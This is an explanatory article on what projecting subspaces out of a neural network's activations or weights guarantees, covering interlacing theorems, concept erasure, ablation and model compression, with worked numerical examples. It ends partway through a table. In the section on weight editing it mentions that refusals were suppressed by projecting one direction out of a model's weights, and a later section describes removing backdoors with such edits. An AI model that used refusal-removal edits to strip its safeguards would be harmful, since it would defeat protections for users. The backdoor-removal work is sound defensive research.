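# What projecting out a subspace guarantees about a neural network's spectrum and behaviour

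## Directions, spectra and what counts as a guarantee

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. Researchers who study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, often try to learn what the intermediate lists represent by deleting part of them. They pick one or a few directions in the space of these numbers, such as one that seems to track gender or toxic language, and project them out of the network's internal values or its weights. They then draw a conclusion from what is left, which may concern a matrix, what someone could still extract from the numbers, or how the edited network will behave. The mathematics of projection can completely settle a conclusion about a matrix, but it settles very little about behaviour unless one also knows a good deal about the rest of the network.

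### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. At each layer it holds a vector for every token: a list of d numbers, where d runs from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Such a vector is an activation. Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector already there, so the vector at any depth is a running sum. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of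 the field, write out its value after layer ℓ, which amounts to

h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything the attention heads and MLPs of layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h₀ is the token's vector before any layer has acted on it. Nothing in the sum disappears by itself. What one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless some part adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do just that. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part reads it. The scale depends on the vector's own size, so deleting one direction can change how strongly everything else registers.

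The parts read and write using matrices. A matrix W is a table of numbers that turns a vector h into another vector, Wh. Each entry of Wh is the dot product of a row of W with h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. An MLP applies a reading matrix, then a fixed nonlinear function to each entry (the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero), then a writing matrix whose output is added to the residual stream. An attention head has three reading matrices and one writing matrix. The entries of these matrices are the weights, which stay the same after training, while activations change with each input. A researcher can therefore delete a direction from the activations while the model runs, or alter the weights once so that a part no longer writes the direction or no longer responds to it.

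### Concepts as directions

A direction is a vector u of length 1, where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The dot product u·h is how far a vector h extends along u, and is zero when the two are perpendicular. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to such a direction, so that u·h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding or subtracting a multiple of u shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The idea draws heavily on work with word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman".

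*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) documents mixed evidence for linear representation. Researchers have found directions for film-review sentiment, political leaning and the link between a country and its capital. But in the models they examined, the days of the week lie on a circle, and they found no linear representation for relations that rarely occur in text, such as that of a company to its chief executive. The result also depends on which concept is tested. In a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, linear classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black stones from white ones but 99% accurate at telling "my" stones from "yours". Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

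A direction need not line up with any single entry of the vector. One could rotate the residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model does, so the stream's individual entries have no special status. Entries inside an MLP do, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Researchers call these entries neurons, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found them to be as sparse a set of features as those produced by sparse autoencoders, a popular decomposition tool. Deleting a single neuron may therefore be a sensible way to delete a concept inside an MLP, but there is little reason to expect the same of deleting a single entry in the residual stream.

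### Projecting a direction out

The vector u = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1. Its dot product with the activation h = (2, 1) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the part of h along u is 2u = (1.2, 1.6). Subtracting this part from h leaves (0.8, −0.6).

The matrix Q = uuᵀ picks out the part of a vector along u. Its entry in row i and column j is the product of the i-th and j-th entries of u, so here Q has rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The identity matrix I leaves every vector unchanged, so P = I − Q removes the part along u. P has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). To remove k directions at once, one picks k mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace, adds their uuᵀ matrices to get Q, and again takes P = I − Q. P is an orthogonal projection regardless of what the directions mean or how the researcher found them.

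Every orthogonal projection P has three properties. First, applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once. For example, Ph = (0.8, −0.6) has dot product zero with u, so a second application has nothing to remove. Second, P leaves vectors perpendicular to the removed subspace unchanged, such as (4, −3) here. Third, P moves each vector by exactly the length of its removed part. Here h moves by 2, the length of (1.2, 1.6). By Pythagoras, the squared length of h is the sum of the squared lengths of its removed and kept parts, 5 = 4 + 1. P therefore never lengthens a vector, and Ph is the point of the kept subspace closest to h.

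Other projections lack some of these properties. An oblique projection also deletes a subspace, but that subspace is not perpendicular to the one it keeps. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y, 0) deletes the direction (1, 1), and applying it again changes nothing. But it sends (1, −1), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), to the longer vector (2, 0).

Projecting out a subspace preserves only the vectors perpendicular to it, so it also alters other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Models may well represent more concepts than they have dimensions (the superposition hypothesis), in which case the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with five unit vectors in a plane, 72° apart. When concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the activation is f₁ + f₂, and its dot product with f₁ is 1.31 rather than 1, because f₂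 contributes cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Projecting out f₁ removes that component from f₂ and shortens it to 0.95. Projecting out both f₁ and f₂ removes all five concepts, since the two vectors span the plane. A space of thousands of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the damage to other concepts can be far smaller there, but the definition of P does not guarantee that it is zero.

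### Eigenvalues, singular values and covariance

A projection also changes a matrix's eigenvalues, which summarise how the matrix stretches space. Suppose a matrix A is symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns leaves it the same. If A turns a nonzero vector v into a multiple of itself, Av = λv, then v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. A symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvalues, counting repeats, and one can always choose perpendicular eigenvectors for them.

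An important example is the covariance matrix Σ of a model's activations. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over many inputs, of the i-th number's deviation from its mean times the j-th number's deviation from its mean. Along any unit vector u, the activations have variance u·(Σu). If Σ has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2), it turns (2, 1) into (12, 6) and leaves (1, −2) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 6 and 1. The activations then spread most along (2, 1), with variance 6, and least along (1, −2), with variance 1.

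Projecting out u = (0.6, 0.8), as before, gives activations with covariance matrix PΣP. Its eigenvalues are 2, along the kept direction (0.8, −0.6), and 0, along u, so the projection removes 5 of the 7 units of total variance. The remaining eigenvalue, 2, lies between the original eigenvalues, 1 and 6. This would be true for any choice of u, and it is the smallest case of a family of theorems called interlacing.

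Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not square, so eigenvalues describe them badly. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) turns (0, 1) into (2, 0), which is twice as long, but its only eigenvalue is zero. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches vectors. The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped, and the largest is the greatest factor by which W lengthens any vector. In the example they are 2 and 0. The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values, or of its eigenvalues if it is symmetric, from largest to smallest.

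### From word vectors to model weights

In an influential early case, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) computed a gender direction from differences between word vectors, such as "he" minus "she", and removed it from words that ought to be neutral. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked pairs with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains linear classifiers for a concept and projects out the directions they use. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reported that one well-chosen projection protects about as well as 35 such rounds and disturbs the rest of the space less. *LEACE* (2023) gave a closed formula for the smallest edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept. From 2024 researchers also applied projections to the weights of language models. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in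 *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, compared activations on toxic and harmless sentences, took the leading singular vectors of the differences as a toxic subspace, and replaced MLP writing matrices W with PW. Arditi and colleagues (2024) suppressed refusals by projecting a single direction out of a model's weight matrices. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) extends this edit to sets of directions to erase knowledge. Work on erasure has since moved past linear methods. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains fresh classifiers on the edited representations to see what information remains.

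### Algebraic, statistical and behavioural claims

An algebraic claim, such as that PΣP has eigenvalues 2 and 0, is about a matrix. It can be proved from the matrix and the removed subspace alone, and it holds without exception, whatever the direction represents. Such claims can also describe part of a network's computation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, considers an attention head that turns an internal vector a into Wa and adds it to the residual stream. Replacing W with W(I − uuᵀ) subtracts exactly (u·a)Wu from what the head adds, which is a fixed vector times a number that depends on the input. (Multiplying on the left instead, as Uppaal and colleagues do, stops a part of the network from writing along the removed direction.) The identity does not imply that the other heads and MLPs still add what they did before. Khemais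 has to assume that separately, and shows that it generally fails in a real layer, because removing part of a head's output also changes what the MLP after it receives.

Statistical claims concern what predictors can infer from activations drawn from some distribution. Under Ravfogel and colleagues' formal definition, a set of vectors guards a concept, relative to a class of classifiers, if no classifier in that class predicts the concept better than always guessing the most common label. *LEACE* defines guardedness in terms of prediction loss instead. Establishing guardedness requires naming the class of predictors and either knowing how activations and labels vary together or having a large sample from the distribution on which the guarantee is to hold.

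Both conditions matter in practice. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. Guardedness over a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee guardedness over its parts. In a collection of biographies, a linear classifier may be unable to predict gender across all professions together but still able to predict it among the nurses.

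A behavioural claim is about outputs, for instance that a model will stop producing toxic text once a certain direction is removed. Deriving such a claim would require knowing how every later part of the network uses the edited activation, and whether any part writes the removed direction back. Researchers seldom know this for a large model, so they measure the edit's effect on stated inputs and compare it with a control. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed doing this for linguistic properties by removing a property and checking whether the model gets worse at its main task. A classifier that reads the property from the activations cannot replace this test, because it can succeed on properties the model does not need.

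Projecting out a direction fitted to a behaviour can leave some of that behaviour in place, even though later layers receive exactly zero along the direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports two runs of an experiment that projected a direction out of the residual stream at all 80 layers of a language model. The direction was fitted to a response pattern called derailing, using a different half of the items in each run. Derailed answers fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one run and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. Projecting out a random direction instead left 19 and 23, so the fitted direction clearly mattered.

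The random direction in that experiment is a necessary control. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared removal methods on three tasks, and on two of them random projections hurt the model's main-task performance more than iterative nullspace projection did. A researcher who had looked only at the drop in performance after nullspace projection would have attributed it to the missing concept. Random projections never hurt performance more than the two more targeted methods, mean projection and LEACE.

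## Compression, ablation, truncation and deletion compared

Researchers use "removing a subspace" for several operations that produce different matrices and networks. The table defines these operations, where Q is the orthogonal projection onto the removed subspace and P = I − Q.

| Operation | Acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | a square matrix A | PAP |
| One-sided projection, output side | a weight matrix W | PW |
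| One-sided projection, input side | a weight matrix W | WP |
| Truncation to rank r | a weight matrix W | W with only its r largest singular values kept |
| Deletion of a term | a sum t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ | the same sum without t₁ |
| Mean replacement | an activation h with average μ | Ph + Qμ |

A weight matrix's inputs and outputs often lie in different spaces. For example, an MLP's writing matrix W maps neuron values to the residual stream. PW removes a residual-stream direction from the matrix's output, WP removes a combination of neurons from its input, and the two P's usually differ in size.

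### A worked example

Let W = diag(10, 6, 3, 1), and remove the direction u = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Projecting out u does not change the third and fourth coordinates, so 3 and 1 remain singular values whether we project on the left or right of W. The only direction left in the first two coordinates is v = (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2. We have Wv = 8v + 2u and Wu = 2v + 8u.

WP removes the input's component along u before W acts. It maps u to zero but still maps v to 8v + 2u, so its output can have a component along u. The vector 8v + 2u has length √(64 + 4) = √68 ≈ 8.25, and the singular values are therefore √68, 3, 1 and 0.

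PW deletes u after W has acted, so v becomes 8v and u becomes 2v. Nothing comes out along u, but an input along u still has an effect. The singular values are again √68, 3, 1 and 0. Compression does both: PWP turns v into 8v and u into zero, which leaves 8, 3, 1 and 0. The gap between 8 and √68 comes entirely from the 2 that connects the removed direction to the kept one. (Interlacing theorems bound what remains for any matrix and any subspace.)

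PW and WP share a spectrum here only because W is symmetric. For the earlier matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), removing (1, 0) on the output side gives the zero matrix, while removing it on the input side leaves the matrix unchanged.

Compression is the natural operation for a covariance matrix, because projecting activations turns Σ into PΣP. It also describes an attention head if one edits both the matrix that reads the content the head copies and the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. The product of these two matrices, A, maps the stream to itself, and the edits turn it into PAP. An MLP has a nonlinear function between reading and writing, so no single matrix A describes it. If one edits only the writing matrices, the spectrum of a compression belongs to a matrix that the edited network doesn't contain.

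Truncation uses W itself to choose which directions to remove. Any matrix is a sum of pieces σpqᵀ, each of which takes the input's component along a direction q, scales it by a singular value σ and outputs the result along a direction p. Truncation to rank r keeps the r pieces with the largest σ. With r = 3, W becomes diag(10, 6, 3, 0), whose spectrum is 10, 6, 3, 0. This matrix is at distance 1 from W, measured by the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, and no other matrix of rank 3 or less is closer. PW also has rank 3, but its distance from W is √68, more than eight times as large, so the number of directions removed is a poor guide to how much of the matrix is lost.

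Truncation removes the directions that contribute least to the matrix, whereas ablation removes a direction chosen for its meaning, which may contribute a lot. Uppaal and colleagues, for example, removed the leading singular vectors of a matrix of activation differences, not those of W.

### Deleting a term and projecting the sum

The residual stream is a sum of contributions, so a researcher can also remove one contribution without changing the others. Suppose one component writes (3, 0) and another writes (1, 2), for a total of (4, 2). Deleting the first component's term leaves (1, 2). Projecting the direction (1, 0) out of the total leaves (0, 2), because the projection also removes the 1 that the second component wrote along that direction. Khemais points out that the two operations give the same result for every choice of coefficients only when the directions of the remaining terms are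 perpendicular to the removed ones.

Deleting a neuron is different from projecting out the direction it writes along. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) writes an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons, with neuron j contributing its value aⱼ times column j of the writing matrix. Setting column j to zero deletes that neuron's term. Other neurons, other layers and the embeddings can still write along column j's direction, so a classifier may still find information there. Projecting the direction out of the whole stream prevents that, but it also removes part of every other column that overlaps with column j. That a neuron no longer contributes therefore doesn't imply that the stream no longer contains its direction, or vice versa.

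Setting column j to zero is an input-side projection, WP, that removes the direction along neuron j. In this sense, any input-side edit to a writing matrix deletes a term, the (u·a)Wu of Khemais's identity, where a is the component's internal activation. In the worked example, a = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the original component writes (10, 0, 0, 0). After the input-side edit it writes (5, −3, 0, 0). The deleted term, (5, 3, 0, 0), is a multiple of Wu, not of u, and the output still has a component of √2 along u. The output-side edit gives (5, −5, 0, 0), which has no component along u.

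### Replacing the removed part by its mean

Projection sets an activation's component in the removed subspace to zero, which may be an unusual value for that component. Suppose the subspace is spanned by u = (0.6, 0.8), and the activations' components along u have mean 3 and variance 5. Projection turns the activation (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), as before. Mean replacement sets the component to 3 instead of zero, which gives (2.6, 1.8).

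Replacing the removed coordinate with its mean and projecting it to zero both make it constant, so both leave the covariance PΣP and the same spectrum. But the average squared distance that activations move is 5, the variance, under mean replacement and 5 + 3² = 14 under projection to zero. The mean minimises this distance among all constants. A smaller movement need not mean a smaller change in behaviour, which has to be measured separately.

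Mean replacement needs no extra components, because a constant input to a linear layer acts as a bias. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) proves that fixing neuron j at a constant c is equivalent to deleting column j from the next weight matrix and adding c times that column to the next bias. For c = 2 and a column (3, −1), the bias changes by (6, −2). Asiaee also shows that the mean is the constant that minimises the average squared change in the network's output scores when those scores depend linearly on the neuron. For other measures of loss, the best constant can differ from the mean.

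Mean projection is an ordinary orthogonal projection. It takes the direction between the average activations of two classes and sets each activation's component along that direction to zero.

### Editing weights or activations: one component

Editing a single component's weights gives the same network as intercepting its output each time the model runs. Khemais proves this for a component that computes an activation c and writes Wc into the stream.

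1. The network computes c before it applies W, so editing W cannot change c.
2. Multiplication of matrices is associative, so (PW)c = P(Wc). The component with edited weights therefore writes exactly what the interception would have produced.
3. All other weights are the same in the two networks, so every later part receives the same input and computes the same output.

The same argument covers input-side edits, since (WP)c = W(Pc). If the component adds a bias b, an output-side edit must also replace b with Pb. The argument also requires that no other part of the network use W, since editing W would change that part too.

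Khemais tested the result on five small transformers trained to recall values from a list, using 400 inputs for each. The score that decided between two candidate answers typically had a magnitude of 3.9 to 8.5, and the two methods' scores never differed by more than 0.000008, which is rounding error. When Khemais estimated the removed subspace from different data for the activation method only, the difference reached 6.6. Close agreement therefore confirms that both methods used the same projection, but it is no evidence that the projection removes the right direction, because any error in choosing the direction affects both methods equally.

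The equivalence extends to several components if one intercepts and projects each component's output during the edited run. It can fail if one instead projects outputs saved from the original run, because changes to earlier components then don't affect later ones. Khemais's results on outputs concern the size of the resulting discrepancy.

### Editing weights or activations: the whole stream

Keeping a direction out of the entire residual stream takes more than one edit. With activations, one projects the stream after the embeddings and again after every addition. With weights, one edits everything that writes. Suppose the stream h already has no component in the removed subspace, so that Ph = h. When the next component adds Wz, the projected sum is P(h + Wz) = h + PWz, which is also what an edited W would produce. Repeating this for each addition shows that the two networks are identical,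 if all of the following hold:

- The weight edit covers every writer. This means the output matrices of all attention layers and MLPs, the token embeddings, and any position embeddings that the model adds to the stream.
- It covers their biases. A single missed bias pushes every token by the same amount along the removed direction, and later layers inherit it.
- The removed subspace is the same at every layer.
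- Nothing between an edited matrix and the stream can move a vector out of the kept subspace.

*Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where such an edit provably changes no output. LayerNorm, the common form of layer normalisation, first subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. This removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1) before any part of the network reads the stream, so it can be removed from the stream itself. The paper shows that the stream's entries average to zero throughout if and only if the entries of the initial embeddings and of every network component's output do, which requires recentring the embeddings, the output matrices and the biases. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* of TransformerLens, a library for studying language models, offers the same edit and lists the token and position embeddings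 among the weights that write to the stream.

The last condition most often fails because of learned gains. After rescaling a vector, a normalisation layer usually multiplies each entry by its own learned number, which can restore a component that the projection removed. For example, (1, −1) has no component along (1, 1), but gains of (1, 2) turn it into (1, −2), whose dot product with (1, 1) is −1. Rescaling alone cannot do this, because it changes only the vector's length.

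Learned gains can interfere with projecting a writing matrix, depending on where they are applied. In most large transformers, normalisation comes between the stream and the reading matrices, so its gains never rescale what a component writes. The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, and Jiang and colleagues note that learned gains there can undo the centring. If a gain directly follows a writing matrix, one can multiply it into the matrix and then project the product. This does not work if a normalisation step separates the two. The correct edit would then turn the list of gains into a full matrix, so it is simpler to project the activation.

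Gains in the usual position do matter when editing the reading matrices. With gains (1, 2), a stream component along (1, 1) reaches the reading matrix as (1, 2), and projecting out (1, 1) there still leaves (−0.5, 0.5). Absorbing the gains into the reading matrix before projecting fixes this. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for storing models at low numerical precision, also absorbs the gains before it rotates a network's weights.

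Even then, editing all the readers is not equivalent to editing all the writers, because reader edits leave the component in the stream, where it still counts towards the length by which normalisation divides. For example, removing the part of (2, 1) along (0.6, 0.8) shortens the vector from √5 to 1. Normalisation then divides by 1 if the writers are edited but by √5 if only the readers are, so the readers' remaining input is 2.24 times smaller in the second case.

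Many useful weight edits are not meant to remove a direction from the whole residual stream. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker trained into a model. They edit the attention and MLP output matrices only in layers 12 to 34, using a different direction at each layer, so the embeddings and earlier layers can still write along any of those directions. The edit is also an oblique projection, because it has to preserve the components along four directions associated with refusing harmful requests. In two dimensions, if the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the edit turns the vector (1, 0) into (1, −0.75). This removes the backdoor component and preserves the protected one, but makes the vector 25% longer.

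Kim and colleagues also found that protecting the refusal directions in the weights was not enough to protect them in the activations. Given the same input, each edited matrix produces the same output along those directions as the original, but edits to earlier layers change that input. They therefore edit one layer at a time, recompute the activations, and fit a further correction to the MLP output matrix. The finished edit had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared.

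### Projection and model size reduction

None of the projections above makes a stored matrix smaller. In the worked example, W and PW both have 16 entries. PW has lower rank than W but more nonzero entries, six rather than four.

Projecting activations adds to a model's storage and computation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) projects directions out of a 5,120-dimensional stream at three layers of a model during training. The full projection matrix P would have 26 million entries per layer, so the code stores the k removed directions as the columns of a thin matrix B and computes h − B(Bᵀh). This adds little overhead, but the model keeps all its original weights, must also store B, and performs two extra multiplications at each of the three layers.

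Saving storage requires changing coordinates so that each removed direction becomes its own coordinate, then deleting those coordinates everywhere. In the coordinates v, third, fourth and u, the example matrix has rows (8, 0, 0, 2), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 8). Deleting the last row and column leaves diag(8, 3, 1), which is the compression PWP without its zero row and column and has only 9 entries.

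In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) did this to whole language models. They first absorb the gains and the mean subtraction of each normalisation layer into neighbouring matrices. They can then rotate the stream without changing the model's output, by applying the rotation to the embeddings and to every output matrix and bias, and undoing it in every reading matrix and in the final matrix that scores the next token. They choose the rotation so that the last coordinates carry little of the activations' size, then cut off the corresponding rows and columns, which gives an approximation of the original model. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while the model kept 99% of its performance on test tasks.

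Each layer can use its own coordinates, but the stream passes from layer to layer by addition, so each change of coordinates between layers needs its own stored matrix. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) gives the size of this matrix as the square of the retained width. For a stream cut from 4,096 entries to 3,072, each matrix has 9.4 million entries.

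Interpretability researchers often remove a single direction, which would save almost nothing even if they also deleted the coordinate. Jiang and colleagues put the saving at 1/d for a stream of d numbers, or 0.02% when d is 4,096. Graphics processors also tend to handle 4,095 numbers less efficiently than 4,096, and in some tests Jiang and colleagues had to pad the vector back to its original length with a zero.

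A low-rank matrix can also be stored as the product of two thinner ones. For an m × d matrix of rank r, the two factors have r(m + d) entries, so factoring saves space only when r is below md/(m + d), which is half the width for a square matrix. PW in the example has rank 3, and factoring it would take 24 entries instead of 16. In *Revealing the Utilized Rank of Subspaces of Learning in Neural Networks*, Garg, Koguchi and colleagues (2024) projected each layer's weights onto the subspaces that its inputs and outputs occupy, then factored them where this helped. For ViT-L/16, an image classifier, the ranks averaged 20% of the maximum, and the model shrank to 25% of its parameters with no loss of accuracy after further training. For the much smaller DeiT-Tiny, the ranks averaged 86% of the maximum, and 99% of the parameters remained.

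Neurons are easier to delete than directions, since each neuron has its own entry in the activation vector. Asiaee's constant replacement removes the neuron's row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. This does not work for a combination of two neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the network has to compute both before it can discard the combination.

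*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) distinguishes "projected" from "realised" reduction. A projected model describes its hidden layers with fewer coordinates but still stores the full network. To produce a realised model, they count the useful directions in each layer, then train a new, narrower network with layers of those widths. On handwritten digits, this cut the number of parameters from 400,906 to 106,323 and lowered accuracy from 96.60% to 95.45%. Because the small network has newly trained weights, its accuracy shows that a network of that width can do the task, but not how the original network would perform with the other directions projected out.

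## Interlacing and the spectrum that remains

After k directions are projected out, each remaining eigenvalue lies between two original eigenvalues at most k places apart in the sorted list. This is the Cauchy interlacing theorem, also called the Poincaré separation theorem. Applying it requires only the original spectrum and k. A version for singular values covers weight matrices.

### The theorem and its proof

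Let A be a symmetric matrix with n rows and eigenvalues λ₁(A) ≥ λ₂(A) ≥ … ≥ λₙ(A). After removing a subspace of dimension k, n − k dimensions remain. The compression PAP maps this kept subspace to itself and has n − k eigenvalues there, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₙ₋ₖ. The theorem states that for every i from 1 to n − k,

λᵢ₊ₖ(A) ≤ μᵢ ≤ λᵢ(A).

The n × n matrix PAP has k additional eigenvalues, all zero, which belong to the removed directions. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so these zeros come last and don't change the numbering of the others. If A has negative eigenvalues, the zeros fall in the middle of the list and shift the numbering, so the comparison must exclude them.

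For k = 1 the two lists alternate, λ₁ ≥ μ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ, which gives the theorem its name. The covariance matrix with eigenvalues 6 and 1, which was left with the eigenvalue 2 after one projection, is an example with n = 2. For k = 10 the ranges for the μᵢ are wider and overlap, and μ₁ can lie anywhere between λ₁₁ and λ₁.

The proof compares values of x·Ax for vectors x of length 1. Each such x equals a sum c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, where v₁, …, vₙ are perpendicular unit eigenvectors of A with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Then x·Ax = c₁²λ₁ + … + cₙ²λₙ. The squares c₁², …, cₙ² add up to 1, so x·Ax is a weighted average of the eigenvalues.

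This leads to the min-max description of eigenvalues. For any subspace S, let m(S) be the smallest value of x·Ax among the unit vectors in S. Then λᵢ(A) is the largest value of m(S) over all subspaces of dimension i. The span of v₁, …, vᵢ attains this value, because x·Ax there is a weighted average of λ₁, …, λᵢ, and its smallest value is λᵢ, reached at vᵢ. No subspace of dimension i has a larger minimum, because each one shares a unit vector with the span of vᵢ, …, vₙ, which has dimension n − i + 1 (the two dimensions add up to n + 1, one more than the whole space has). For that shared vector, x·Ax is a weighted average of λᵢ, …, λₙ, so it is at most λᵢ.

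Interlacing follows in four steps.

1. If x lies in the kept subspace, then Px = x, and so x·PAPx = x·Ax. The min-max description of μᵢ is therefore the same as that of λᵢ(A), except that S must lie inside the kept subspace.
2. A maximum over fewer subspaces cannot be larger, so μᵢ ≤ λᵢ(A).
3. The span of v₁, …, vᵢ₊ₖ has dimension i + k, and the kept subspace has dimension n − k. Both lie in a space of dimension n, so they overlap in at least (i + k) + (n − k) − n = i dimensions.
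4. Every unit vector x in the overlap has x·Ax ≥ λᵢ₊ₖ(A). The kept subspace therefore contains an S of dimension i whose minimum is at least λᵢ₊ₖ(A), and so μᵢ ≥ λᵢ₊ₖ(A).

Where μᵢ falls within its window depends on how the removed directions align with the eigenvectors. For one direction u in two dimensions, the remaining eigenvalue is (u·v₁)²λ₂ + (u·v₂)²λ₁. In the covariance example, (u·v₁)² = 0.8 and (u·v₂)² = 0.2, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. The more closely u aligns with the top eigenvector v₁, the closer the remaining eigenvalue is to λ₂. In any number of dimensions, every list that satisfies the inequalities for k = 1 arises from some choice of u, so narrowing the windows requires more information about u.

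### Singular values

The squared singular values of PW are the eigenvalues of (PW)(PW)ᵀ = P(WWᵀ)P. This is a compression of the symmetric matrix WWᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W. Applying the theorem to WWᵀ and taking square roots gives

σᵢ₊ₖ(W) ≤ σᵢ(PW) ≤ σᵢ(W),

where any singular value beyond the end of the list counts as zero. For an input-side projection WP, one uses WᵀW instead. *Singular Value Inequalities* (2021) proves the case of deleting a matrix's last column in this way, which amounts to projecting out one input coordinate.

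Robert Thompson proved a more general version in 1972. If one deletes k rows and l columns of a matrix, the i-th singular value of the remaining matrix lies between the original σᵢ₊ₖ₊ₗ and σᵢ. The same bounds hold for removing any k output directions and l input directions, because one can first rotate the coordinates to line up with them.

For W = diag(10, 6, 3, 1) and k = 1, the three windows are 6 to 10, 3 to 6 and 1 to 3. Removing (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 on the output side left √68 ≈ 8.25, 3 and 1, and the compression PWP left 8, 3 and 1. Both lists fit these narrow windows, which hold for the compression because W is symmetric and the eigenvalue theorem applies directly. For a matrix that is not symmetric, removing a direction on each side can shift the list by two places, so with the same singular values Thompson's windows would be 3 to 10, 1 to 6 and 0 to 3.

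### How much of the spectrum can disappear

If P projects out k directions, the largest singular value of PW is at least σₖ₊₁(W). Removing ten directions, for example, can reduce the greatest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector to σ₁₁(W), but no lower.

Projection can also reduce the number of singular values at or above any threshold t by at most k, and it cannot increase that number. If N singular values of W are at or above t, with N > k, then σ_{N−k}(PW) ≥ σ_N(W) ≥ t, so at least N − k singular values of PW are also at or above t.

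The windows are narrow when neighbouring singular values are close together. If all 4,096 singular values of a matrix equal 1, removing any ten directions leaves 4,086 singular values that must also equal 1, because their upper and lower bounds are both 1. If instead the first singular value is 100 and the other 4,095 are 1, removing one direction leaves 4,094 singular values at exactly 1, but the largest can be anything from 1 to 100, so we can't tell from the theorem whether the edit removed the dominant direction or missed it.

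W is a sum of pieces σpqᵀ, each of which outputs along its own direction p. Projecting out the output directions of the k largest pieces deletes those pieces and leaves the others unchanged, so the new spectrum begins with σₖ₊₁ and every singular value reaches its lower limit. Truncation to rank k does the opposite, keeping the k largest pieces and discarding the rest. If we instead project out the output directions of the k smallest pieces, every singular value reaches its upper limit.

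The Eckart–Young theorem also gives this lower bound. If the distance between two matrices is the largest singular value of their difference, no matrix of rank at most k is closer to W than W's rank-k truncation, which is at distance σₖ₊₁(W). The removed part, QW, has rank at most k and differs from W by PW, so the largest singular value of PW is at least σₖ₊₁(W).

### The total amount removed

For the total size of a matrix there is an exact identity rather than an inequality. Let ‖W‖ be the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. P and Q split each column of W into two perpendicular parts, so Pythagoras gives

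‖W‖² − ‖PW‖² = ‖QW‖².

For a single removed direction u, the loss ‖QW‖² is σ₁²(u·p₁)² + σ₂²(u·p₂)² + …, where pⱼ is the output direction of the j-th piece. Each squared singular value is weighted by the square of u's component along its output direction. The table shows four choices of u for W = diag(10, 6, 3, 1), where ‖W‖² = 146.

| Removed direction u | Remaining singular values | Loss ‖QW‖² | Share of ‖W‖² |
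|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 6, 3, 1 | 100 | 68% |
| (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | 8.25, 3, 1 | 68 | 47% |
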